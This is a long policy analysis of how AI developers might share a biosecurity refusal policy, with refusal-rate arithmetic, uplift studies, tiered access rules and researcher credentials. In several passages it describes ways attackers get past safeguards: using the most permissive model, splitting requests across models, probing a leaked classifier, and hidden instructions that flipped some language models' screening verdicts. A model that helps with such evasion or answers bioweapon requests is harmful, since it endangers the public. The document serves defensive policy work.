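Overlap in the requests that models fail to refuse makes little difference when one model is much less strict than the rest, because an attacker can get most of the answers from that model either way. Overlap matters a great deal when the models are about equally strict. With four models that each refuse 90% of requests, an attacker who tries them all has a 34% chance of getting an answer if the models fail independently, but only a 10% chance if they all fail on the same requests.

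The BioTIER results fall between these extremes. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.0% of the restricted prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5%, Grok 4.20 68.0% and GPT-5.5 52.3%. At least one of the four would have answered about 75% of the prompts if their refusals were independent, and about 48% if they overlapped completely. The actual figure was around 60%. The comparison is approximate because the researchers counted a prompt as refused if the model declined at least seven times out of ten. GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the answered prompts, Gemini and Grok together added about nine percentage points, and Claude added none.

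The most permissive model matters even more when all 52 models are counted. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, and the other 46 added nothing. Someone prepared to use DeepSeek-V3.1 has little reason to try other models, however strict Anthropic becomes.

The formula leaves out how good the answers are. If the permissive model performs poorly at biology, its answers may be worthless, so refusal rates matter most for models that can give real help. The formula also assumes one attempt per model, though a user can try again after a refusal. All 52 models refused the same ten BioTIER prompts in at least seven attempts out of ten, but they refused only four prompts in every attempt. A common minimum also would not prevent a person from splitting work across several models so that no single request breaks any one model's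 policy.

This arithmetic gives developers that are already strict a reason to coordinate. Persuading a capable but permissive competitor to tighten its rules could protect the public much more than further tightening their own, which would add little.

### Whether the answers help anyone

Differences in refusals matter only if a model's answers give real uplift. Two studies tested this with novices, using models from about the same period, and reached very different results.

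Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied biology tasks done on a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI could use several models at once and compare their answers, much as an attacker could.

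Novices who used AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as participants without AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who used only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. The safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

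The study had few participants, and some had experience testing AI models. They also knew whether they had AI help, which may have affected how hard they tried. Above all, answering a biology question correctly falls well short of showing that someone could make an experiment work.

As METR (2026) recounts, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that would help a novice in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access only to the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus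 from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference is well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the participants who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest.

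The trial found no significant effect, but too few people finished the core tasks to rule out that the models helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish them. Because fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures, even when its members did not finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation behind the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

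Participants used models without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain the weak result. The study by Zhang and colleagues, in which participants did face safeguards, found much more uplift. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. A novice can copy a correct answer from a screen, but lab work also requires choosing materials, handling cells and noticing when something has gone wrong.

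How much uplift would be dangerous is a matter of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Given the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues, an effect that large is unlikely for mid-2025 models. However, the forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, so their outbreak estimates deserve caution.

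Both studies are more than a year out of date. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, but this was the company's assessment of its own model, not a laboratory trial.

A decisive trial may never take place. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, said in a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times that nobody can test the whole process without having someone build a bioweapon. In the same article, Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology.

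The evidence is therefore stronger for refusing a narrow set of requests than for refusing a broad one. If current models do give dangerous help, the harm could be enormous, and refusing the few hundred most dangerous kinds of request does little to hinder science. Blocking ordinary virology certainly hinders researchers, and no laboratory study has yet shown that it has a benefit.

### The case for keeping policies different

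If every developer followed the same policy, a mistake in it would affect everyone. If the policy overlooked a dangerous topic, every company's models would answer questions about it. If it restricted a harmless topic by mistake, a virologist refused by one model could no longer turn to a competitor's. BioTIER recommends that developers adopt a shared baseline, but it also warns that uniform rules could create shared blind spots.

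Separate policies have not prevented such blind spots. On one high-risk theme, which the BioTIER researchers do not name for safety reasons, most of the 52 models answered every prompt. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model overall, answered half of them. A common minimum based on what developers already refuse would not have covered this theme either, but outside experts found it by working from a list of threats.

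Differences between developers' policies also let researchers compare rules and see which work, which would be impossible if every company copied Anthropic. For example, other models did not change as Gemini did between May and July, and the contrast shows that a developer can refuse many more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. The BioTIER researchers also found that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, whose refusals concentrate on practical questions. If conceptual answers turn out to be little use to attackers, Anthropic could relax that part of its policy.

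Developers also serve different users. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a consumer assistant open to anyone should not have to meet the same standard as a controlled platform for verified life scientists. A single policy for both would be too loose for the public or too strict for the scientists.

A common minimum would restrict developers much less than a common policy, because they could keep experimenting with how to handle dual-use research, borderline questions and requests from verified researchers. At present, only ten of the 398 prompts are refused by all 52 models, and nine of those are in the highest-risk set. Developers could extend that list considerably before reaching topics on which they have good reasons to differ.

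This answers the objections about variety and different users better than the one about shared mistakes. If the minimum omits something dangerous, a company can still refuse it, but no participant may answer a request that the list covers by mistake. If the list wrongly included a technique that vaccine makers need, they would lose help with it from every participating developer at once, and no participant could show that answering was safe.

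## What would a shared refusal policy say?

To refuse the same requests, developers would need rules that different companies and their models apply in the same way. These rules would have to consider the subject, what the user wants done, and who the user is. A list of forbidden topics would not be enough. In one pair of tasks written by Wintermute and colleagues, one is to help produce a toxin and the other is to help produce an antitoxin. Both involve the same kind of routine laboratory instructions, so a rule against "toxins" would block people making antitoxins as well as poisoners.

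### Building the policy

Developers could adopt *BioTIER*'s division of subjects into ordinary biology, dual-use biology and a narrow group of highest-risk topics. Ordinary biology includes general or widely known information about dangerous subjects, so a student could still get an answer about how a past pandemic spread.

A user can ask a model to explain something, troubleshoot it, design it or carry it out with tools, and the risk generally rises in that order. After an explanation, the user still has to do the work. Troubleshooting supplies experience that a novice lacks, and a design may give the user something new. A model that carries out a task with software or laboratory equipment may leave the user little to do. For this reason, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), warns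 that specialised tools connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight.

A shared policy could sort users into three tiers: public users, verified researchers and approved projects. The checks that Carter and Butchello propose fit these tiers well. To verify a researcher, a developer could hold a video call or inspect government identification, then look for publications or an employer with a relevant mission. To approve a project, the developer would also check grant documents and contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

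The model can then answer, answer in general terms, ask for authorisation or refuse. When it asks for authorisation, it tells the user which approval the request needs and how to apply. A general answer to a restricted question would still pass *BioTIER*, whose graders count generic information as a refusal if it replaces the specific information the user wanted.

The table below combines these parts. It is an illustration, and no developer has adopted it.

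| Subject and type of request | Public user | Verified researcher | Approved project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary biology:** any request | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| **Dual-use biology:** explain or troubleshoot | Answer in general terms | Answer | Answer |
| **Dual-use biology:** design | Refuse | Ask for authorisation | Answer within the project's scope |
| **Dual-use biology:** carry out with tools | Refuse | Ask for authorisation | Ask for authorisation for each new task |
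| **Highest-risk topics:** any request | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Approval covers only the work that the project described. For anything else, its members remain verified researchers.

### A worked example: an animal vaccine

Suppose a university group is developing a live attenuated vaccine, one that contains a live but weakened pathogen, for farm animals. Until someone vets the group, its members count as public users. A model will explain how such vaccines work, what trials involve and how regulators assess safety. If a researcher asks why her vaccine strain grows poorly, the model lists common causes but does not diagnose her experiment. If she asks it to suggest changes to the strain, it refuses.

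Once a developer has verified her, the model will diagnose the problem. It still won't design changes to the strain, but it now tells her how to apply for project approval. The application takes time, but it gives a reviewer facts to check, such as who funds the work and whether the university's biosafety committee oversees it.

With approval, the model can help her design weakened versions of the named pathogen for the named animals. If she wants it to run the design software itself, someone has to authorise that task first. If she moves on to another pathogen, she needs a new approval.

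The model will refuse to help anyone make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, extend it to new hosts, or get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Vaccine developers may have a good reason to ask about related topics, because they need to know whether a weakened strain could regain its strength. The model could discuss in general terms how regulators assess that risk, but would refuse to design the stronger strain.

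No wording will draw this boundary perfectly, since knowing what weakens a pathogen can also indicate what makes it dangerous. Carter and Butchello list possible misuses for eight kinds of biological AI tool, including those for vaccine design. Project approval reduces the problem, except in the case of insiders, because the developer learns who is asking and why.

### Existing categories and where they conflict

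Developers already roughly agree on when a model needs safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum found in an issue brief that their published biosafety thresholds all depend, with slight variations, on whether the model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. A shared refusal policy would still have to specify which requests to block. Several existing classifications could help, but they were designed for different purposes.

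The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies safeguards rather than requests. Its five groups cover limiting what a model knows, shaping how it responds, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping others, such as DNA suppliers, defend themselves. In July 2025, every member's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring. The Forum still labelled user verification as experimental then, but OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes that depend on it. The taxonomy helps separate the decision about how to respond to a request from the decision about how to enforce that response. Companies can agree on the action in each cell of the table and still use different safeguards to enforce it. The Forum also cautions that outright refusals may lead malicious users to vary their approach, which makes misuse less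 visible. Developers should therefore keep watching for patterns among the requests they refuse.

Carter and Butchello sort specialised biological AI tools into four risk levels by how far someone could misuse them. A tool's level rises if, for example, its developers trained it on new experimental data or it works across many organisms. Vetting depends on both the risk level and the form of access. A user needs a specific project to download a complete high-risk tool, but only a legitimate reason to use it on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests. Most of the leading chatbots run on their developers' servers, so this reasoning would support somewhat lighter vetting for them than for downloadable tools.

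*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts training data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data belongs to level 0 and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on traits such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics, and level 3 covers data on traits such as transmissibility in families likely to infect humans. Level 4 covers data on human pandemic viruses with traits enhanced beyond those of known natural strains. Researchers would work with data from the two highest levels inside a secure computing environment.

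In the US, the Select Agent list names pathogens and toxins that the health and agriculture departments regulate, while separate policies on dual-use research cover experiments based on what they might produce. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* points out that the dual-use policies bind only institutions that accept federal research grants, so a private AI company may fall outside them. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the 2024 dual-use guidance, so developers would be unwise to tie a shared policy to its exact wording.

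| Source | What it sorts | What the strictest level requires | What the vaccine group would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Butchello | Biological AI tools | A specific project to download the tool, or a legitimate reason to use it online | Access to even a high-risk tool, after checks |
| *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* | Training data | Screening in advance and a secure environment | Level 2 for many animal viruses, level 3 if the family is likely to infect humans |
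| *BioTIER* | Requests to a model | Refusal for everyone except biosecurity testers | Access for verified researchers, but possibly not if the pathogen is a select agent |
| US rules | Pathogens and experiments | Depends on the rule | Depends on the pathogen, the experiment and the funder |

These approaches conflict most over the riskiest material. Carter and Butchello would give sufficiently vetted users access to the most dangerous tools, and the data levels work similarly. *BioTIER* would have models refuse the highest-risk requests from almost everyone. Refusal seems the better rule for a general chatbot, because one wrongly approved user could do great harm.

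They also cover different biological agents. Levels 1 to 4 name only viral data, so data on bacteria and toxins falls into level 0 by default. *BioTIER* and the Select Agent list cover both. A refusal policy copied from the data levels would let models answer anyone's questions about dangerous toxins.

A third conflict is over whether to restrict named pathogens or dangerous effects. A list of names is easy to apply, but it blocks harmless questions about listed pathogens and misses dangerous work on unlisted ones. Refusing to help even verified researchers with select agents, as *BioTIER* allows, could shut out our vaccine group, since the agriculture department's part of the select agent list exists to protect livestock and crops. It would be better to let researchers on an approved project name a listed pathogen and get help with only that one.

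Rules based on effects are harder to apply consistently. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises American policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but uses the same phrase to define its own data levels. It proposes that an expert board turn those definitions into objective rules. Developers would have to write similarly objective rules before two companies could be expected to classify a request the same way.

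### What developers could share

Developers could share written rules, labelled examples, test sets or trained classifiers. Each makes decisions more consistent than the one before, but would also do more damage if leaked. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* offers a starting point for deciding who should see what. Under this scheme, evaluators publish their general methods and main findings. They share detailed methods and threat models only with trusted networks, which can include other developers. They share specific vulnerabilities and private datasets only with those who need them to reduce the risk.

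By that standard, developers could publish most of their written rules, and scientists would also know what to expect. They would have to keep a few details private, such as which high-risk theme most models miss in *BioTIER*, because naming it would point attackers to the gap.

Written rules alone do not make models behave alike. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, describes how the company turns its policy into training examples. Staff give a model the policy and a request, and it writes several possible answers with its reasoning. Another model discards answers that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. A third model rewrites the reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy. The company then trains the new model on these examples without the policy, so that it learns to apply the principles itself.

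A second developer could interpret the policy differently at any of these steps. Even if it trained on the same examples, its model might refuse at a different rate. When Reflection AI used a model about five times larger for safety training, with the same data and method, unnecessary refusals fell by nearly half, but the larger model also handled about 3% fewer harmful requests correctly. These figures cover every kind of harm in the company's policy, not only biology.

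Labelled examples would nevertheless settle many disputes that written rules leave open. Each could consist of a request and the correct action for each user tier. Pairs that differ in one respect, like the toxin and antitoxin tasks, would be the most useful because they show where the boundary lies. Training on such pairs could also make safeguards less sensitive to surface wording. However, a large collection of restricted requests would show an attacker what experts think is worth asking. Developers can reduce that danger by sharing requests and labels without answers, and by keeping the most hazardous requests within a trusted network.

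Test sets can also be used to check whether companies have reached the same result. They lose their value if developers train on them, because a model can then pass the test without having learned the rule. SecureBio, which offers *BioTIER* to developers for checks before release, keeps some prompts back to detect this. Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of their most dangerous prompts from the public.

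Companies would have to share the scoring method too. Reflection AI ran *BioTIER* on its own model with fewer repetitions than SecureBio used and with different AI models as graders. Two graders can disagree about whether a vague answer counts as a refusal, so scores from the two set-ups are not strictly comparable. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* describes the wider lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

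Developers would come closest to making identical decisions if they shared a classifier. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes similar software for screening plans to edit the human genome. It applies fixed rules to a structured plan and returns one of three decisions: allow, flag for review or refuse. When the researchers hid manipulative instructions in the text around a plan, some language models changed their verdict from "block" to "allow", but the rule-based software did not. The researchers published the software with numerical summaries of hazardous proteins but no sequences, which shows that developers can share a screening tool without sharing all the dangerous material behind it.

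The results also show that such tools are far from settling ordinary requests. The software refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all of them came from three templates. If each template counts as one test, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 63%. The software also needs a structured plan as input. A chatbot would have to turn a user's ordinary language into such a plan in every conversation, and Ali and colleagues did not test that step.

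A leaked classifier would be worse than a leaked rule. An attacker with a copy could try different wordings in private until one passed, and that wording would work at every company that relied on the classifier. Developers could instead send requests to a classifier on a central server, but that would pass their customers' questions to an outside body. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining safeguards that fail independently, and a single shared classifier would go against that advice. Developers would do better to publish most of the rules, share examples and tests within a trusted network, and train their own classifiers.

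When someone finds a weakness in shared material, the other participants need to know before the public does. The Frontier Model Forum suggests keeping such findings private until a developer has fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. Under a shared policy, participants would have to delay publication until the slowest of them had made the fix, or accept that publishing sooner might expose that participant's users.

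### A common minimum or a uniform rule

A common minimum would fix only the bottom row of the policy table, while a uniform rule would fix every cell.

Weidener and colleagues used five criteria to write a set of requests that any model should refuse, and developers could draft the minimum in the same way. Each request must involve a target already flagged as high-risk, such as a select agent, an agent listed by the Australia Group (countries that coordinate their export controls), or one that laboratories must handle at biosafety level 3 or above. It must also explicitly aim to increase harm, ask for practical instructions, and have no defensive or medical purpose. Finally, it must be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that a model should refuse it.

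The last criterion would keep the list short and make disputes rare. The purpose criterion works in a test, but in practice an attacker could easily exploit it by claiming to be making a vaccine. A stated purpose should therefore make no difference to requests in the bottom row. Purpose should matter for dual-use requests, but the developer should learn it through vetting, where someone can check it.

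A common minimum only tells companies what to refuse, so a participant could comply fully while blocking most of virology, which would affect scientists more than attackers. A uniform rule would prevent this by also requiring models to answer ordinary questions, but it would commit every company to the same judgement on dual-use work, where the evidence is weakest. A reasonable compromise would make the bottom row binding, set an expectation that models answer ordinary biology questions, and have each company publish how it treats the rows in between. Our vaccine group could then at least find out which developer would help before applying to all of them.

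### Drafting, appeals and revision

Whoever drafts the policy's categories decides which scientists need permission. SecureBio developed *BioTIER*'s categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others. Several AI companies helped fund this work, but funders had no role in developing the categories and did not review the paper before submission. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders of biological tools, among others, and asked for comments on a full draft at a workshop.

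Both processes are better than leaving the work to AI companies, which have an interest in keeping customers happy and avoiding blame. A drafting group would also need working researchers from the fields its rules would restrict. Someone who makes animal vaccines is more likely than a chatbot developer to notice that a proposed rule would block a routine safety test.

Appeals would need to cover two kinds of complaint. A researcher may accept the rules but believe that a developer has put her request or project in the wrong category, which the developer can correct itself. Or she may think the category itself is wrong, which only the policy's drafters can correct for everyone.

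Committees at the US National Institutes of Health decide who may use certain genetic data, and they can take months. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and they have little or no way to appeal. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* therefore calls for guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. A person should also review the difficult cases. Carter and Butchello report that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted human judgement rather than automated checks alone.

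The policy would need regular revision as models improve and new threats appear. Each version should carry a date so that companies know which rules a test or approval refers to. Reviewers should be as willing to remove restrictions as to add them.

Outbreaks need a faster procedure. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing such data quickly can greatly benefit public health. Developers could likewise temporarily treat verified researchers' work on that pathogen as an approved project. If the disease in our example began spreading between farms, other laboratories could start work on a vaccine without waiting for separate approvals. Developers would still block the highest-risk requests for everyone.

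## How could one vetting decision count with several developers?

A shared refusal policy would give verified researchers and approved projects more help than the public, so someone has to decide who qualifies. A credential would let several developers rely on one decision. Biologists already use similar arrangements to access genetic data and order hazardous DNA. The harder questions are whose checks developers should trust and who suffers when a check goes wrong.

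### From application to revocation

A prototype called KYR-Bio shows how a credential could work from start to finish. Chew built it at a hackathon in April 2026 and tested it on invented applicants (*Know Your Researcher Bio*, 2026). Suppose our virologist uses a finished version.

She applies by giving her identity, her employer, the purpose of her work and the activities she wants approved. She also supplies evidence and completes a structured interview. A reviewer then checks her claims. Software can summarise the evidence, but only a person can approve the application. The reviewer may grant a narrower scope than she asked for.

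The reviewer could work for the researcher's university or for an independent issuer. The university knows whether she works there and whether its biosafety committee has seen the project. An independent issuer has less reason than her colleagues to do her a favour, and it can serve people who have no university.

The issuer signs the approved credential with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the issuer signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The credential contains a pseudonym, the approved scope, a trust level, an expiry date and the fingerprint of a second key that is kept on the virologist's device. Her application file stays with the issuer.

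When she asks a model for restricted help, the developer's system sends her device a fresh challenge that only the second key can answer, so someone who has copied the credential but does not have the device fails this check. The developer also checks the signature, whether it recognises the issuer, whether the credential is still valid, and whether the request is within scope. KYR-Bio accepts status information up to five minutes old and refuses access if it cannot get any. The developer then applies its own policy and allows the request, refuses it or sends it to a person, so two developers can accept the same credential and still make different decisions about the same request. A privacy-preserving credential could also hide which approved researcher is asking.

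Approvals need renewing because people change jobs and projects. In *After the Award*, a study of the public terms of AI access programmes for academics, Lavinda (2026) records a standard term of 365 days and a high-risk term of about 182 days for Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. A researcher could still leave her laboratory a week after renewal. To catch such departures, CINECA's *Passport is the glue between the researcher, data and computing*, on access to sensitive research data, recommends checking at each login that the researcher still belongs to her home organisation. The organisation's login system can confirm this automatically.

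If something goes wrong, the issuer revokes the credential, and every developer rejects it at the next check. One report of a stolen credential to the issuer would therefore end the thief's access everywhere. A mistaken report would also lock out an honest researcher everywhere, so the issuer would need a quick way to restore her access.

KYR-Bio passed all of its tests, including 22 cases of accepting or refusing a credential. These results show that the software follows its rules on invented data, but not that a reviewer would recognise someone who was lying. The main evaluation also only simulated the check on the user's device.

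### Who is liable when a check fails

Existing programmes offer little guidance on liability. Lavinda had AI models code the terms of ten access programmes in two independent passes. One pass found five programmes that did not state who was liable for use, and the other found seven. Both classed liability under Anthropic's life sciences programme as shared. OpenAI's biology terms put much of the risk on the customer. Neither company relies on somebody else's vetting yet, so neither has had to settle who would be liable if it did.

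The table shows one reasonable way to divide liability. The parties would have to establish it by contract, and national law could change the result.

| Step | What could go wrong | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| **Application** | The researcher lies about her work | The researcher |
| **Checks** | The reviewer skips an agreed check | The institution or issuer that did the checking |
| **Signing** | The issuer approves the wrong scope or loses control of its key | The issuer |
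| **Presentation** | The researcher lends out her device or hides its theft | The researcher, and her institution if it knew |
| **Local checks** | The developer accepts an expired credential or a request outside its scope | The developer |
| **Renewal** | Nobody reports that the researcher has left | The institution, or the issuer if it renewed without asking |
| **Revocation** | A revoked credential keeps working | The issuer until it updates the status list, then the developer |

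Liability is difficult to settle when a reviewer does everything properly and still approves the wrong person. If issuers had to pay for every such mistake, few would take the job, and those that did might approve only famous universities. Exempting them from all liability would give them less reason to be careful. Making an issuer liable for skipping agreed checks, but not for every bad outcome, avoids both problems. This rule would do little to compensate the victims of a biological attack, since the damage could exceed what a university or non-profit issuer could pay.

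### Institutions that vouch and developers that watch

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes making research institutions responsible for most of the vetting. The scheme is for biological AI tools, but its reasoning also applies to chatbots. Software cannot reliably detect whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so developers would judge whether to trust the person designing it. The approach comes from banks' know-your-customer checks.

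The scheme has three tiers of checks, all applied to the same user. In Tier I, a researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity and role and vouches for her purpose. The developer keeps a list of trusted institutions, based on signs such as a biosafety committee, federally funded research under established oversight, and past compliance. It requires more of institutions for riskier models.

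In Tier II, software screens the model's outputs for resemblance to known pathogens or hazardous functions. When it finds a match, a human reviewer compares the output with the researcher's stated purpose. Someone working on influenza vaccines could easily explain designs that resemble viral proteins. The reviewer would investigate further if the same designs came from a user who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes.

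Tier III tracks behaviour over time. Repeated flags or unusual access patterns can justify a review even if no single request would. A person, rather than the software, decides whether to suspend the account. The scheme thus combines what the institution knows about its researcher with what the developer can see of their requests.

Feldman and colleagues say that developers could adopt this immediately, using approval processes that institutions already have. Lavinda's experience suggests that some institutions are less ready. Her university required staff to consult its technology department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether her group could use a 25-seat AI workspace it had been awarded, with only public or unrestricted information. After 18 days she had a ticket but no substantive answer. This is one case, reported by the applicant herself, but a university that cannot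 decide about an ordinary AI workspace in that time would struggle to vouch for virology projects.

Wybitul matches the check on a user to the risk of the answer's content. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, but users must prove their identity to get gene-editing protocols and hold a biosafety certification to get answers about viral surface proteins. The system refuses ambiguous requests from unverified users by default, because an attacker could otherwise split a plainly harmful question into several innocent-looking ones and combine the answers.

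Wybitul's argument is strongest for requests that models already refuse. Honest users lose nothing, because they can either accept the refusal or go through vetting and get an answer. Safety need not suffer if the vetting is strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Honest users are worse off when a developer demands vetting for answers it now gives freely. But he estimates that even a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that a commercial identity check costs under $2 per user.

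The 0.85% is an average over all the model's users, including people who never ask about biology. For a virologist, most work questions could be affected. The two proposals fit together well because Wybitul's categories could determine how much vetting a request needs, and an institution could do the vetting.

### Passports for genetic data and exemptions for DNA orders

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) publishes a standard for researcher "passports". A scientist who wants to study restricted human genetic data normally needs permission from the body that controls it. Under the standard, that body issues a digital "visa". The scientist uses her passport to present her visas to the service that holds the data or the computers for analysing it, and the service checks them and decides whether to let her in. Some visas describe her role, while others give permission to use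 a particular dataset.

As of November 2023, GA4GH listed five projects, including the Human Cell Atlas, that had implemented passports and the associated login system, and eleven that were planning or developing them. ELIXIR, a European network for biological data, was the first to implement passports, according to CSC, Finland's scientific computing centre. CSC's own services for sensitive data check permissions automatically when a researcher logs in.

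These projects show that institutions can recognise each other's signed statements. They provide less evidence that one body's judgement can replace another's, because permission to use one dataset does not give access to the others. An AI credential that several developers treated as sufficient would go further than these projects do. The potential harm also differs, since misuse of genetic data mainly threatens the privacy of the people who provided it.

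SecureDNA is a closer parallel to the AI problem. Its system, launched in late 2022, lets DNA manufacturers screen orders against a secret database of hazardous sequences. If a legitimate researcher needs one of those sequences, her biosafety officer can sign an exemption certificate. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the procedure partly from the source code. The certificate lists the permitted sequences and names a physical authenticator device. The researcher submits the certificate with her order and a one-time code from the device. The system verifies the code, checks whether the order matches a hazard, and then checks whether the certificate covers the match.

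A certificate can also let its holder issue narrower ones. The head of a lab could hold an exemption for several sequences and give a student an exemption for only the sequence she needs. AI developers could do the same for approved projects. Anthropic already lets a verified principal investigator add lab members to its plan for scientists, but a narrower credential would also limit what each member could ask.

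Sherman and colleagues found weaknesses in SecureDNA that matter for any shared credential. Its servers could not verify which DNA maker they were communicating with, a flaw that version 1.1.0 of the software fixed. In the version the researchers analysed, the one-time code was not tied to a particular order, so a dishonest recipient could reuse it. If AI credentials had the same fault, someone who compromised one developer could use its visitors' approvals at another. KYR-Bio guards against this by tying each challenge to one developer and one requested scope.

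### One decision or five

Suppose five developers each vet applicants separately. Assume that each passes 10% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones, and that their decisions are independent. A malicious person who applies to all five has the following chance of at least one approval:

**1 − 0.90⁵ = 41%**

An honest person's chance of at least one refusal is:

**1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%**

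If the developers instead share one decision with the same error rates, 10% of malicious applicants get access and 5% of honest ones are refused, and each mistake applies at all five companies.

| Arrangement | Malicious applicant reaches at least one developer | Malicious applicant reaches all five | Honest applicant shut out of at least one | Honest applicant shut out of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
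| Five separate decisions | 41% | 0.001% | 23% | Almost 0% |
| One shared decision | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| One shared decision, then a light check by each developer | 9.7% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 5% |
| Five issuers, any of which opens all five developers | 41% | 41% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Under either of the first two arrangements, a malicious applicant gains access to an average of 0.5 developers' models, so sharing changes only how that access is distributed. Shared vetting is much safer if an attacker needs only one capable model, because he gets one chance to pass instead of five. It is worse if he needs several models, perhaps to split up the work so that no company sees all of it.

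Shared vetting would refuse fewer honest researchers than separate vetting, but each refusal would be more serious. Under separate vetting, about 2,260 of 10,000 honest applicants would be refused by at least one developer, though nearly all of them could use another. Under shared vetting, 500 would be refused by every developer.

Real decisions would overlap, as models' refusals do, since a forged letter that convinces one company may well convince the next. The more the companies' mistakes overlap, the closer the 41% falls towards 10%, and the less safety developers gain by sharing decisions. Sharing would still save applicants and reviewers a lot of repeated work. A shared issuer might also bring the figure below 10%, since it could put the resources companies now use for five reviews into one thorough review.

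The third row assumes that each developer's own check stops half of the malicious applicants who hold a credential and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones. These checks barely change a malicious applicant's chance of reaching at least one developer, but they halve the average number of developers he reaches. Developers therefore have good reason to keep checking users after accepting a credential, especially if their checks draw on different evidence, such as behaviour on their own service.

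The arrangement in the last row is the one to avoid, because an applicant rejected by one of several recognised issuers can apply to the next, and a single approval gives access through every participating developer. Developers could prevent this by assigning each applicant to one issuer, for example by country or institution, with a separate body for appeals. Alternatively, issuers could tell each other about refusals, but this would mean sharing information about people who may have done nothing wrong.

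### Affiliation as evidence of intent

An institution's endorsement shows that someone can supervise and discipline a researcher, but it is much weaker evidence that the researcher means no harm. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, Anthropic reported five cases in September 2026 in which users' work could have supported the development of biological weapons. Several involved research institutions. One was a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute.

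In another case, a researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* quotes Anthropic's description of the researcher as working in "a credible institutional context". Anthropic's safety classifiers had kept the researcher on weaker models, and the company judged that Claude provided only limited uplift.

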